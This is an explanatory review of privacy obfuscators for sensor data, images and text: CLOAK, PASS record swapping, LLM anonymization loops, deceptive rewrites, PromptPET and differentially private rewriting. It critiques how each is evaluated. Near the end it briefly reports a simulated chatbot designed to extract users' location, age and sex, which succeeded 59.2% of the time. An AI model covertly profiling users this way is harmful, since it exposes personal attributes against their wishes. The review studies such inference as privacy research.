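Diffusion is slow because the network has to run in each of the 50 cycles. On a desktop graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, PrivDiffuser took 136.4 milliseconds per MotionSense window and CLOAK took 28.9, about 4.7 times as fast. The diffusion network takes up nearly all of that time, so most of the speedup comes from shrinking the data it processes. The complete PrivDiffuser model takes up 532 megabytes, compared with 306 for CLOAK.

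Yang and Ardakanian also ran CLOAK on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for running AI in devices such as robots. It processed 128 windows in 26.05 seconds, or 203.5 milliseconds per window. In their setup, a new window starts every 200 milliseconds, so they say this speed closely matches what real-time use requires.

However, it is slightly too slow to keep up with the recording. Processing 128 windows takes about 26 seconds, but they cover only 25.6 seconds of new data, so the device would fall about a minute behind for every hour of recording. Batching adds a further delay because the first window waits about 25 seconds for the batch to fill before processing starts. This delay matters little for a daily exercise summary but would be a serious problem for detecting falls. Yang and Ardakanian suggest that faster software or lower numerical precision could reduce the processing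 time.

The workload would also be about 13 times smaller if the windows didn't overlap. The test doesn't show that CLOAK can run on a phone, because much of the software for running neural networks on phones can't fully calculate the gradients that the last term of the guidance formula needs. Yang and Ardakanian acknowledge that CLOAK also takes more computation to train and run than obfuscators based on adversarial training.

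### What retrained attackers found

Yang and Ardakanian tested CLOAK on MotionSense against two retrained attackers: a convolutional network like their raw-data attacker, and a Transformer with nearly three times as many parameters. Each identified gender with about 93% accuracy on the original recordings.

| Retrained attacker | Accuracy on released recordings | Standard deviation over five runs |
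|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 54.00% | 1.26 |
| Transformer | 57.00% | 0.02 |

Chen and colleagues report a majority baseline of 57.0% for gender on MotionSense, using the same four activities and window length. The Transformer could therefore have scored 57% by predicting "man" every time. Yang and Ardakanian compare both results with 50%, which makes the Transformer look slightly successful. The tiny variation between runs is consistent with a classifier that gives almost everyone the same label. Separate accuracies for men and women would show whether this happened.

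Constant guessing would be a good sign for CLOAK, because it would mean that the Transformer found no usable trace of gender even after training on the true labels. On the same dataset, retrained attackers reached about 80% to 84% against the six adversarially trained obfuscators in *PASS*. The comparison is rough because those obfuscators also hid identity and the attackers had different designs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that CLOAK is much harder to attack with a retrained model.

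The released recordings could still contain information about gender, because accuracy can miss a leak when the classes are unequal. Cross-entropy on new recordings would be a more sensitive test. An attacker that knew only the class proportions would score 0.683 nats, so a lower score would reveal a leak.

The convolutional network's result is even weaker evidence of what remains in the data. The network reached only 54.4% accuracy on its own training recordings, below the roughly 57% it would have reached by always answering "man". Yang and Ardakanian see its difficulty in training as evidence that CLOAK removed the information, but it could equally mean that this network and training procedure don't suit the released data. Song and Shmatikov's de-censoring attack shows that a different procedure can recover information that a retrained classifier misses.

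The choice of dataset also matters. MotionSense was the easiest case for PrivDiffuser, since activity guidance alone brought the raw-data attacker down to 51.3%. MobiAct would be a harder test, because the same attacker reached 67.3%. The best evidence about retraining for PrivDiffuser on MobiAct is the lowest mutual-information estimate, 0.451. If that figure is in nats and correct, an ideal attacker could identify gender with at least 82% accuracy, even with guidance away from gender.

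Neither attacker pooled windows from the same user, although the overlap between windows could make pooling more effective. Each sensor reading falls in about 13 windows, and CLOAK generates each window from fresh noise, so releasing every window would give the service about 13 different versions of the same moment. Averaging their features could reduce the random variation and make any consistent trace of gender easier to detect.

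## Swapping each record for another from a fixed pool

PASS replaces the user's record with a real one from a fixed pool, whereas PrivDiffuser and CLOAK generate a new recording for every release. The pool normally holds 4,096 records drawn at random from PASS's training data. For example, PASS might replace a woman's recording of the word "seven" with a man's recording of the same word, or with another woman's. Chen and colleagues designed the selection so that the word usually stays the same while the gender is random. They train PASS without an attacker, so it can't lower its loss by confusing one.

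### How PASS picks a replacement

A neural network f turns the original record x into a list of 512 numbers. Each pool record x' also has a list of 512 numbers, g(x'), which the training software adjusts directly. The probability of releasing x' in place of x is

P(x' | x) = exp( cos(f(x), g(x')) / τ ) / Σ exp( cos(f(x), g(x'')) / τ )

where the sum covers every record x'' in the pool. The cosine similarity, cos, runs from −1 to 1, and τ controls how strongly the choice favours the most similar records. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.01, so an extra 0.01 of similarity makes a record about 2.7 times as likely to be the replacement. If a pool had only three records, with similarities of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.85, their probabilities would be about 73%, 27% and 0.5%.

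Training repeats four steps:

1. The software takes a small batch of training records and computes f(x) for each.
2. It calculates the probability of every possible swap between the batch and the pool.
3. It computes the loss from these probabilities and the labels for the private and useful attributes.
4. It adjusts the network f and the pool's lists of numbers to reduce the loss.

The finished obfuscator needs no labels for a new recording. The phone computes f(x), works out the 4,096 probabilities, uses them to draw one pool record at random, and sends that record.

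### What the three loss terms do

The loss has one term for private attributes, one for useful attributes and one for everything else:

loss = −Σ H(X'|S) + λ Σ log|U| · (average of −log P(U' = U | X)) + μ H(X'|X)

The two sums run over the private and the useful attributes. U' is the useful label of the released record, and |U| is the number of classes. The paper's main text has minus signs before the second and third terms, which would reward the wrong digit and scattered swaps. But the paper's proof has plus signs, and the patent application for the method, *Systems and Methods for Utility-Preserving Private Attribute Suppression* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also describes minimizing both terms.

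In this example of how the terms work together, the pool holds four recordings, of a man and a woman each saying "one" and "two". Gender is the private attribute and the digit is the useful one. Half the users are men and half are women, each digit is equally common, and half of every group speaks quickly. Speaking speed is not a listed attribute. The table compares four swapping rules, with results in bits. It uses λ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the defaults for one private and one useful attribute.

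| Swapping rule | H(X'\|S) | Digit penalty | H(X'\|X) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit, same gender | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Any of the four at random | 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.6 |
| Same digit, random gender | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1.8 |
| Same digit, man's voice for fast speakers and woman's for slow ones | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |

The first term rewards spreading each gender's releases over the whole pool. The first rule replaces men's recordings only with the two men's recordings in the pool, so the release reveals gender. The other three rules spread each gender's releases equally over all four recordings, so the release reveals nothing about gender.

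The second term penalizes releasing the wrong digit, which makes the completely random rule the worst of the four. The third term rewards giving each original few possible replacements, so it favours the last rule, which still hides gender but also preserves the speed of the original speech.

Under that last rule, the man's voice is a code for "fast", whether or not the released recording sounds fast. A recipient has to learn the code from examples with known labels. Some of what PASS preserves about unlisted attributes may therefore be available only to retrained classifiers.

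### Why a low loss implies a low objective

Adversarial training relies on a classifier's estimate of the leak, which is a lower bound on the actual leak. Chen and colleagues instead prove that their loss, plus a constant, is on average at least as large as the objective I(X'; S) − λ I(X'; U) − μ I(X'; X), summed over the private and useful attributes. Lowering the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the objective.

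The proof starts by writing each piece of mutual information as a difference between entropies. With M private attributes, the objective becomes

(M − μ) H(X') − Σ H(X'|S) + λ Σ H(U|X') + μ H(X'|X) − λ Σ H(U)

The last term depends only on the data. H(X') can't exceed the logarithm of the pool's size, which is 12 bits for 4,096 records, so the proof replaces it with that maximum. It then replaces H(U|X') with the digit penalty, using Fano's inequality, which limits the uncertainty about U by how often a guess at U, here the released record's own label, is wrong. A small batch shows less variety than the whole dataset, so on average it underestimates H(X'|S), which also keeps the loss above the objective.

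Replacing H(X') with its maximum raises the expression only if M − μ is not negative, so μ must be no larger than M, the number of private attributes. The theorem instead requires μ to be no larger than N, the number of useful attributes, which isn't enough when N is greater than M. The default, μ = 0.2N, satisfies the correct condition when there are at most five useful attributes for each private one. All the published combinations satisfy it, although a CelebA test with one private and five useful attributes is exactly at the limit. The error in the theorem therefore doesn't undermine the results, but a designer with more than five useful attributes for each private one would need a μ smaller than the default.

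The ceiling can be far above the true value. Suppose a batch contains 100 women's recordings, each with four equally likely replacements. Together they can cover at most 400 pool records, or 8.6 bits, even if women's releases as a whole cover the pool evenly. The private term would then allow for a leak of 3.4 bits about an attribute that carries at most one bit. The ceiling also applies to the weighted total, not to the leak alone, so high usefulness can offset a leak. The theorem is a good reason to train with this loss, but experiments are needed to show that PASS hides the attribute.

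### Randomized response

In 1965, Stanley Warner introduced randomized response, which uses random answers to protect people in surveys that ask sensitive questions. In the version described in *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets* (2022), a respondent who is asked about illicit drugs flips a coin in secret. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they say "yes" or "no" at random.

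With a fair coin, each answer is true 75% of the time. A drug user is then three times as likely as a non-user to say "yes". As *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) explains, this satisfies local differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The researchers can still estimate the share of drug users in the group. If 35% of people say "yes", the estimate is 20%, because 75% of 20% plus 25% of 80% is 35%.

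Chen and colleagues describe PASS as a generalized form of randomized response in which the random answer is a whole record. Warner's method randomizes the sensitive answer and fixes the probabilities in advance, so each respondent knows the guarantee before answering. PASS learns its probabilities from data so that it can randomize gender while keeping the digit.

The swapping formula has a standard privacy guarantee, but it is useless at the setting PASS uses. Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, apply the same kind of formula to voices, with ε/4 where PASS has 1/τ. By their calculation, PASS's τ of 0.01 corresponds to an ε of 400. The guarantee then allows one original to be up to e⁴⁰⁰ times as likely as another to produce a given release. The learned probabilities may be much safer than this worst case, but the formula alone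 doesn't ensure that.

### The theorem on local differential privacy

Chen and colleagues offer a different guarantee, which limits what an ideal attacker can infer from knowing the true probability of each private class for every pool record. If the KL divergence between these probabilities and the overall class proportions is at most γ nats, they prove that the attacker's average probability for any answer about S differs by at most √(2γ) between any two original records.

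The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to show that no release can move the attacker's probability more than √(γ/2) from the class proportions. Two originals can move it in opposite directions, so the gap between them can be up to twice that. If γ is 0.02, each can move it by at most 0.1, so the gap is at most 0.2. With equal numbers of men and women, the attacker's probability that the speaker is a woman could range from 40% to 60%.

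The limit has to hold for every record in the pool, but training reduces only an average. A pool record that replaces only women's recordings would reveal gender outright. If about 3% of releases revealed gender this way and the rest revealed nothing, the average divergence would still be only 0.02 nats. Chen and colleagues don't report the largest divergence for any trained version of PASS, so the value of γ in practice is unknown.

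An additive bound of 0.2 is also weak by the standards of differential privacy, where the additive allowance is normally tiny. A system that published the gender of a random fifth of its users and released nothing about the rest would satisfy the same bound. The bounds for separate releases add up, so after five releases the total reaches 1 and no longer guarantees any privacy. The theorem also covers only the private attribute, whereas ordinary local differential privacy would limit what the release reveals about the rest of the original record too.

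### Results against retrained attackers

Chen and colleagues tested PASS with retrained classifiers for every attribute. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

| Dataset and attribute | Role | Majority baseline | Original data | Released data | NAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMNIST, gender | Private | 80.0% | 99.7% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| AudioMNIST, digit | Useful | 10.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
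| MotionSense, gender | Private | 57.0% | 98.0% | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| MotionSense, identity | Private | 5.3% | 91.7% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| MotionSense, activity | Useful | 46.6% | 97.8% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| CelebA, gender | Private | 59.4% | 98.9% | 61.3% | 4.9% |
| CelebA, smiling | Useful | 50.8% | 92.9% | 92.2% | 98.3% |
| CelebA, young | Useful | 75.2% | 87.9% | 85.2% | 78.6% |
| CelebA, high cheekbones | Unlisted | 53.4% | 87.6% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
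| CelebA, mouth slightly open | Unlisted | 51.1% | 94.0% | 79.9% | 67.0% |
| CelebA, attractive | Unlisted | 50.8% | 82.0% | 68.9% | 58.1% |

PASS hid the private attributes much better than the six adversarially trained obfuscators against the same kind of attacker. A frozen task model recognized the activity in 96.5% of the released MotionSense windows, because its input is a real recording, usually of the right activity.

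A release can leak information even when accuracy is at the majority baseline, especially on AudioMNIST, where 80% of the speakers are men. The identity result on MotionSense is better evidence. No person accounts for much more than 1/24 of the data, so even a modest clue to identity should raise accuracy above 5.3%. Because identity determines gender, a release that reveals nothing about identity also reveals nothing about gender.

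PASS also allows a more direct check than obfuscators that generate new data. It has only 4,096 possible outputs, and the designer knows the probability of each one for every original. Averaging these probabilities over the men and women in a labelled test set would show how strongly each pool record indicates one gender, and would estimate the leak in bits without relying on an attacking classifier. Chen and colleagues publish a related table for MotionSense, which shows that the gender of the released record is nearly independent of the original person's gender. But this doesn't rule out a leak, because particular men's recordings could still be released mainly in place of women's.

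PASS also remained effective on MotionSense when the attacker had twice as much training data as the designer. The attacker's accuracy stayed at 57.0% for gender and 4.7% for identity, and activity accuracy fell only from 96.8% to 95.6%.

All of these tests evaluate one release at a time, and combining several from the same person could reveal more. In the main AudioMNIST experiment, where only gender was private, a retrained classifier identified the speaker from a single release 49.8% of the time. A service that combined several recordings from each account might identify more speakers, and so learn the gender of any it already knows. The 80% cap on identification applies only to a single release.

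Tsaprazlis and colleagues found evidence of this kind of linking in their voice experiments. Their system picks a donor voice from a pool of 527 and uses it to speak the original words. When it picked a donor separately for each utterance under weak privacy settings, it chose from the same few donors for each speaker. An attacker judging whether two utterances came from the same person then had an error rate of about 26%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the system kept one donor per speaker, the error stayed near 50% at every setting. PASS couldn't reuse one pool record for each user, because the released activity or digit has to change with the original.

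The AudioMNIST and MotionSense tests also use the same people for training and testing, so PASS has learned how to spread those people's recordings over the pool. The results may not hold for new users, because PASS might replace a new user's recordings mostly with pool records that usually replace one gender's recordings.

### Changing the weights and the pool

The weight μ strongly affects what the release reveals beyond the listed attributes. The table shows results on AudioMNIST, with gender as the private attribute and the digit as the useful one.

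| μ | Digit accuracy | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 7.9% |
| 0.05 | 98.9% | 29.2% |
| 0.10 | 97.9% | 44.6% |
| 0.20 | 96.7% | 49.8% |
| 0.50 | 92.1% | 48.6% |

The gender attacker's accuracy stayed between 79.8% and 80.0% throughout. With μ at zero, nothing in the loss preserves unlisted information, and speaker identification is no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues count the higher identification rates as a success, but a user who hides their gender may well disagree. For that user, a μ of 0.01 looks better than the default of 0.20 because it preserves the digit better and reveals much less about who is speaking.

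Increasing λ from 0.1 to 5 raised the digit's NAG from 88.5% to 99.0% without making gender easier to infer. The size of the pool mattered less. Reducing it from 4,096 records to 1,024 left digit accuracy about the same and lowered speaker identification from 49.8% to 45.9%. Using all 24,000 training records as the pool brought no clear benefit.

The pool's mix of men and women made almost no difference to the retrained attacker's accuracy, which was 80.0% whether the pool was 90% men or 90% women. An attacker learns from the pattern of which pool records replace which people, and training can balance that pattern for any mix. The mix would still affect the output of an existing gender classifier, since a pool that is 90% women would make most users sound like women.

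### A smile that PASS does not hide

PASS hides an attribute much less well when the user also wants to keep something closely related to it. On CelebA, Chen and colleagues split six attributes into private and useful ones in several ways. When gender and smiling were private and the other four attributes were useful, the attacker was right about smiling in 70.0% of the pictures, compared with a baseline of 50.8%. When only high cheekbones were useful and the other five attributes were private, the attacker was right about smiling in 83.3% of the pictures, compared with 92.9% of the original pictures.

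Some of this leak is unavoidable because smiling and high cheekbones are correlated. The two attributes agree in about 84% of the pictures, and a classifier recognized high cheekbones with 85.4% accuracy. The best attack on smiling must therefore be at least about 69% accurate, by the limit for correlated attributes. The remaining 14 points may come from the choice of weights or from the difficulty of separating the two traits in a photograph. Chen and colleagues cite these tests as evidence that PASS performs well even with highly correlated attributes, but their combined score averages smiling, which was exposed, with attributes that were hidden well.

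Moving attributes to the useful list can improve the results for those attributes but worsen them for others. With gender private and all five other attributes useful, the NAG for an open mouth rose from 67.0% to 97.9% and for "attractive" from 58.1% to 73.1%, while for "young" it fell from 78.6% to 63.5%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that any change to the private list requires retraining. They argue that retraining PASS takes less computation than retraining earlier obfuscators because PASS only has to compare lists of numbers, not rebuild whole records.

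Nobody seems to have independently replicated these results or published an attack aimed at PASS. Yang and Ardakanian released CLOAK several months later but compared it with ObscureNet, MaSS and PrivDiffuser, so nobody has tested PASS and CLOAK side by side. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) evaluates an unrelated method also called PASS, the Protected Attribute Suppression System, which alters the features that authentication systems use.

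### What a stranger's record leaves out

Each PASS release is one of 4,096 records, so it can carry at most 12 bits of information about the original. Even with a pool of 24,000, the maximum is about 14.6 bits. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.3 bits, which leaves very little for everything else in a photograph or recording. This limit helps explain the losses for "attractive" and "mouth slightly open".

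The released record also contains plenty of real detail that belongs to someone else. A fitness app would correctly report that the user was jogging, but with the stride and pace of the person in the pool. Successive windows could come from different people, so the data might contain impossible jumps between them. If the windows overlap, the app would receive several conflicting versions of the same moment. Chen and colleagues introduce PASS with a cartoon of a user who enjoys sharing selfies, but the method would replace each selfie with a photo of a stranger with a similar smile. That is acceptable for a company that only wants to count smiles, but not for friends who want to see the user.

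Swapping also works only when the pool contains a suitable replacement. AudioMNIST suits this method because every speaker says the same ten words. A pool of 4,096 recordings would not contain a match for most sentences in an ordinary conversation. The system from Tsaprazlis and colleagues avoids this problem by swapping only the voice and synthesizing the original words, but this leaves the words unprotected.

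### The people whose records are in the pool

PASS protects its users by releasing unaltered records of other people from a fixed pool. If the record is a photograph, an attacker can see the pictured person's gender, age and appearance, and may recognize them. On AudioMNIST, the default pool contains about 17% of the training recordings. If the obfuscator runs on users' phones, every phone needs a copy of the pool, so anyone who installs the app could extract all 4,096 records, including those not yet released.

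Swapping also exposes people in the pool to a risk that ordinary publication of a dataset doesn't, because their records circulate under other people's accounts. A recipient who doesn't know about the swap could match a released face or voice to someone in the pool and attribute the user's activity to that person.

Chen and colleagues write that they see no ethical concern or negative societal consequence in their work. Tsaprazlis and colleagues are more cautious about the same design, stating that the released voices are real and that the donors receive no privacy guarantee. They recommend synthetic voices where the dataset's licence doesn't cover this reuse. PASS could use synthetic records too, since its formula uses only a list of numbers for each pool record. The designer would have to check that existing apps could still read these records and that the generator hadn't copied real people's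 records from its training data. Otherwise, the pool should contain recordings from volunteers who understand that strangers will send them out as their own.

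## Rewriting text to hide facts about its author

People who post under a made-up name can give away their home city, age or job without stating any of them. Replacing a post with one from a fixed pool of other people's posts would rarely work, because the pool is unlikely to contain one with the same meaning. The obfuscator has to rewrite the post so that readers get the same message but can't infer the private attribute. A test of usefulness therefore has to check that the rewrite preserves the meaning of the whole text as well as any useful labels, such as whether a review is positive.

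### Inference without labelled examples

An attacker who wants to infer gender from photos or motion data must first train a classifier on labelled records. A large language model has already learned from vast amounts of text, so it can often infer an attribute from a post without further training. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, inferred that the commuter was from Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this turn.

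Staab and colleagues collected comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled eight attributes, including location, age, sex, occupation and income. They then had GPT-4 guess the attributes from each user's comments. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. Accuracy rose with model size, for example from 51% for the smallest version of Llama 2 to 66% for the largest. Today's models are far more capable, so they would probably be more accurate.

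The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agrees with a careful human reader when the comments contain good evidence, not the share of Reddit users it could profile. The researchers inferred the labels from the same comments, sometimes with the help of forum names or a web search, and the users never confirmed them. The test used only the 1,066 labels that the researchers were fairly sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 people and eight attributes.

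Standard anonymization tools give limited protection against this kind of inference. Staab and colleagues used a Microsoft tool to replace names, places, dates and similar details with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the attributes that people found easiest to infer, but by only 8 for the hardest. The tool removes words that state a fact directly but leaves local slang or customs that imply it.

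### Guessing and editing in turn

The same ability can help an author find the clues in a post before publishing it. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, describe a loop with two language models:

1. An inference model reads the text, guesses the private attributes and lists the clues behind each guess.
2. An editing model receives the text and the list, then removes those clues or makes them more general.
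3. The inference model reads the edited text, and the cycle repeats until it can no longer guess or reaches a fixed number of rounds.

Each model receives only the current version of the text, so the inference model cannot use a clue that the editing model has already removed.

Suppose the author of this invented post wants to hide where they live.

| Stage | Text | Guess and clues |
|---|---|---|
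| Original | Missed the last T home from Fenway, so I walked. Good practice for carrying boxes on September 1, when the whole city moves house. | Boston: "the T" is its transit system, and Fenway is its baseball park |
| After round 1 | Missed the last train home from the game, so I walked. Good practice for carrying boxes on September 1, when the whole city moves house. | Still Boston: many leases there start on September 1 |
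| After round 2 | Missed the last train home from the game, so I walked. Good practice for carrying boxes when I move house soon. | Somewhere with trains |

The first round removes the obvious references, leaving the moving date as the best clue. After the second round, the post still says that the author missed a train and will move soon, but the joke about the whole city moving at once is gone.

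The guesses make the editing much more effective. Staab and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to anonymize the posts repeatedly without showing it any guesses. Five rounds of this hid less than two rounds of the loop, and the attacker's final accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than with the loop.

### What the loop hides

Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 of the Reddit profiles, using GPT-4 for both steps and as the final attacker.

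| Text | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Microsoft tool | 66.3% |
| Loop, three rounds | 45.3% |
| Loop, five rounds | 41.6% |

The attacker read all of a user's comments together, up to about 700 words, so this test already includes some pooling of records. The 41.6% is an average over eight attributes and is hard to interpret without a majority baseline for each. The results for location are clearer. After three rounds, the attacker identified the city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after the Microsoft tool, but it still identified the country in 46.1%. References to a city tend to be specific and easy to cut. Guessing the United States for any Reddit user who writes in English might also be right fairly often.

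Some clues are inseparable from the subject of a post. In one of the researchers' examples, the editing model removed every mention of the author's sex from a post about lipstick shades, but the attacker still correctly guessed that she was a woman. The author could avoid this only by writing about something else. The same conflict between entangled attributes arises when an obfuscator tries to hide gender in a photograph but preserve lipstick.

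Fifty people rated the usefulness of 200 rewritten texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, texts from the loop averaged 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving the meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for the Microsoft tool. Extra rounds of protection preserved less of the meaning, with the score falling from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

Using GPT-4 both inside the loop and as the final attacker is a weakness, because the loop stops when that same model can no longer guess. This is similar to scoring an obfuscator with its co-trained attacker. It is less worrying because when Llama 3.1 did the guessing and editing, GPT-4 as the final attacker did only slightly better than against its own rewrites. But the main experiments did not include a retrained attacker, which might use traces of writing style that Staab and colleagues left outside their study.

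Llama can also run on the user's own hardware, whereas sending a post to a company's model for anonymization reveals the original to that company. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) continues this work by training an anonymizer through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another.

### Hiding a fact or suggesting a false one

A rewrite can also lower an attacker's accuracy by pointing to the wrong answer. *Sanitization or Deception?* (Paudel, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post announcing a first baby, which suggests an author in their late twenties. Omitting that the baby is the first would widen the plausible age range. Adding that the birth came during university exams would instead make readers confident that the author is about 21.

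Paudel and colleagues had three language models rewrite synthetic Reddit-style posts in two ways. One prompt asked the model to hide an attribute, and the other asked it to suggest a false value. Llama 3.3 then acted as the attacker, guessing the attribute and stating its confidence. They scored the guesses with

objective leakage = average over topics of log₂(accuracy / prior)

where the prior is the attacker's confidence when it knows only the topic of the conversation. A second score, the confidence boost, replaces accuracy with the attacker's stated confidence. On either scale, a drop of one bit means that the accuracy or confidence has halved. Zero doesn't mean that the text reveals nothing, because the prior may be too confident. The score for income was negative even on the original posts.

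The table shows objective leakage, in bits, when GPT-4.1 did the rewriting.

| Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, original posts | Leakage, original | Leakage, hidden | Leakage, false value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 56.8% | −0.57 | −0.98 | −2.08 |
| Gender | 88.7% | 0.54 | −0.13 | −1.71 |
| Age | 66.5% | −0.18 | −0.51 | −0.86 |
| Relationship status | 73.5% | 0.13 | −0.39 | −2.26 |

Paudel and colleagues give the attacker's accuracy only for the original posts, but the change in leakage gives a rough estimate for the rewritten ones. Hiding gender lowered leakage by 0.67 bits, which multiplies accuracy by about 0.63. That would reduce it to around 56%, not far above a coin toss. The same calculation for age gives about 53%, even though the attacker has several age groups to choose from. Clues to age, such as references to popular culture, are often harder to remove without changing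 the meaning.

Suggesting a false gender would reduce the attacker's accuracy to about 19%, but an attacker who reversed every answer would then be right about 81% of the time. Choosing the suggested gender at random would prevent this reversal from working, as it does when an obfuscator replaces a smile in a photograph.

The attacker's confidence was a better sign of deception. It fell by about 16% when GPT-4.1 hid the author's gender, but by only 4% when GPT-4.1 suggested a false one. Paudel and colleagues also claim that deception significantly increased confidence in wrong answers, citing p-values above 0.05. This is a mistake because they tested for a decrease, and a high p-value means only that the test didn't find one. Their figures mostly show confidence staying near its original level. An attacker who is usually wrong but as confident as before is still a problem for the author,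 who might see unsuitable advertisements or lose a job opportunity because of a false inference.

Common measures of usefulness don't detect this problem. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, GPT-4.1's deceptive rewrites were closer to the originals than its honest ones for all four attributes. For age, the deceptive rewrites scored 0.93 and the honest ones 0.84. This may be because adding one false detail changes little else in a post, while hiding a fact can require removing several true ones.

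Paudel and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed for rewriting. They prompted one model to edit the post, check whether it could still infer the attribute and keep editing if necessary, all in a single response. This used about 0.9 million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), compared with 4.4 million for the loop with separate guesses and edits. They found no statistically significant difference in privacy or usefulness, but the uncertainty is large. With GPT-4.1, the leakage score for gender was −0.13 for the single prompt and −0.34 for the loop, so the loop may still hide gender better.

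### Altering prompts before a chatbot receives them

People also reveal a lot about themselves in their questions to chatbots. The company running the chatbot can use these questions to build a profile of the user, and a rewrite that hides too much will produce a useless answer. Yang, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *PromptPET*, describe a system in which a small language model on the user's device finds sensitive details in a prompt and alters them before sending it. The system can treat each detail in four ways:

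- Redaction removes it.
- Abstraction makes it more general, for example by changing "depression" to "health".
- Replacement substitutes a similar detail, such as "Palo Alto" for "Mountain View".
- Noise keeps it but adds a decoy question, such as a request for a dentist alongside a request for a therapist. The system then removes the answer to the decoy.

Yang and colleagues tested these treatments on 2,182 real prompts, with GPT-4.1 as both the chatbot and the attacker. The attacker inferred a profile from each prompt, using an advertising industry list of demographic groups and interests. The privacy score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the profile inferred from the altered prompt differs from the original profile. The usefulness score averages two measures: how similar the chatbot's new answer is to the original, and how many of the original answer's claims it preserves. A prompt counts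 as a success if it scores at least about 0.5 on both.

| Treatment | Success | Lost usefulness only | Failed to protect only | Failed on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 0.4% | 78.0% | 0.5% |
| Redaction | 39.4% | 25.2% | 31.2% | 4.1% |
| Abstraction | 51.2% | 25.4% | 20.1% | 3.3% |
| Replacement | 41.9% | 24.2% | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| Noise | 73.7% | 7.4% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| PromptPET | 73.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% | 1.1% |

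Replacement kept both privacy and usefulness for 41.9% of prompts, but 21.1% met both criteria without any treatment, so replacement raised the success rate by only about 21 percentage points. About half of the untreated successes were prompts that revealed nothing to profile, which automatically received the full privacy score.

Replacing a sensitive detail often fails because the question is about that detail. Someone who asks about one product has little use for an answer about another. In other cases, the rest of the prompt reveals what the replacement was supposed to hide. The full PromptPET system has the same problem with context. In every prompt it failed to protect, it had found and altered at least one sensitive detail, yet the typical privacy score was zero.

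PromptPET uses learned rules to choose a treatment for each detail. It applied noise to 84.8% of details and replaced only 0.2%, which probably explains why its results are almost identical to those for noise alone.

The high score for noise is weaker evidence of privacy than it looks. The real question remains in the prompt, but the privacy score compares each original interest with an average of related entries in the new profile. A profile can therefore score as private even if it still contains the real interest among the decoys. The provider may also be able to identify the real question by combining prompts from one account, because a user's real interests tend to recur while random decoys vary. Yang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

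They also leave out chatbots designed to draw information from users. Staab and colleagues simulated such a chatbot in 2023, using GPT-4 to play both the chatbot and users instructed not to reveal their location, age or sex. The chatbot still inferred these attributes correctly 59.2% of the time.

### Differentially private rewriting

Unlike these methods, differentially private rewriting provides a formal guarantee, which it achieves by adding random noise to the words. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes, 2026) tests a version that converts each word or short phrase into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The software adds noise to the numbers and outputs the word or phrase closest to the result.

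The method divides the privacy budget ε among the words. Its guarantee is a relaxed form of local differential privacy, which makes words with similar meanings harder to tell apart than words with very different meanings. The strictest setting in the study is ε = 5.2 for a whole review. At that setting, if every word in one review is one unit of distance from its counterpart in another, the first review can be up to e⁵·² (about 181) times as likely as the second to produce a given output, which is a fairly weak guarantee.

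It also damages the text badly. In one example with a budget ten times as large, "Great website, products and customer service" became "anthemic help create, and products or services".

Meisenbacher and colleagues used reviews from Trustpilot and Yelp. The private attribute was the author's gender in the Trustpilot reviews, and which of ten people wrote the review in the Yelp reviews. The useful attribute in both was whether the review was positive or negative. The study's "static" attacker is a raw-data attacker, and its "adaptive" attacker is a retrained attacker. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 when the method divided the budget evenly, averaged over five ways of splitting the text into words and phrases.

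| Reviews | ε per review | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | Original text | 72.1 | 72.1 | 98.2 |
| Trustpilot | 5.2 | 44.2 | 56.7 | 77.9 |
| Trustpilot | 52 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Trustpilot | 260 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Yelp | Original text | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.8 |
| Yelp | 18.7 | 14.6 | 77.5 | 48.1 |
| Yelp | 187 | 30.8 | 81.4 | 49.7 |
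| Yelp | 935 | 72.8 | 88.8 | 84.4 |

The Yelp results at the strictest budget show that testing with only a static attacker can be misleading. The static attacker could hardly identify the authors, but the adaptive attacker, which was retrained, scored 77.5. The classifier for positive and negative reviews scored 48.1 in every run, which suggests that it gave all the reviews the same label. The noise had therefore made the reviews useless for this classification without hiding who wrote them.

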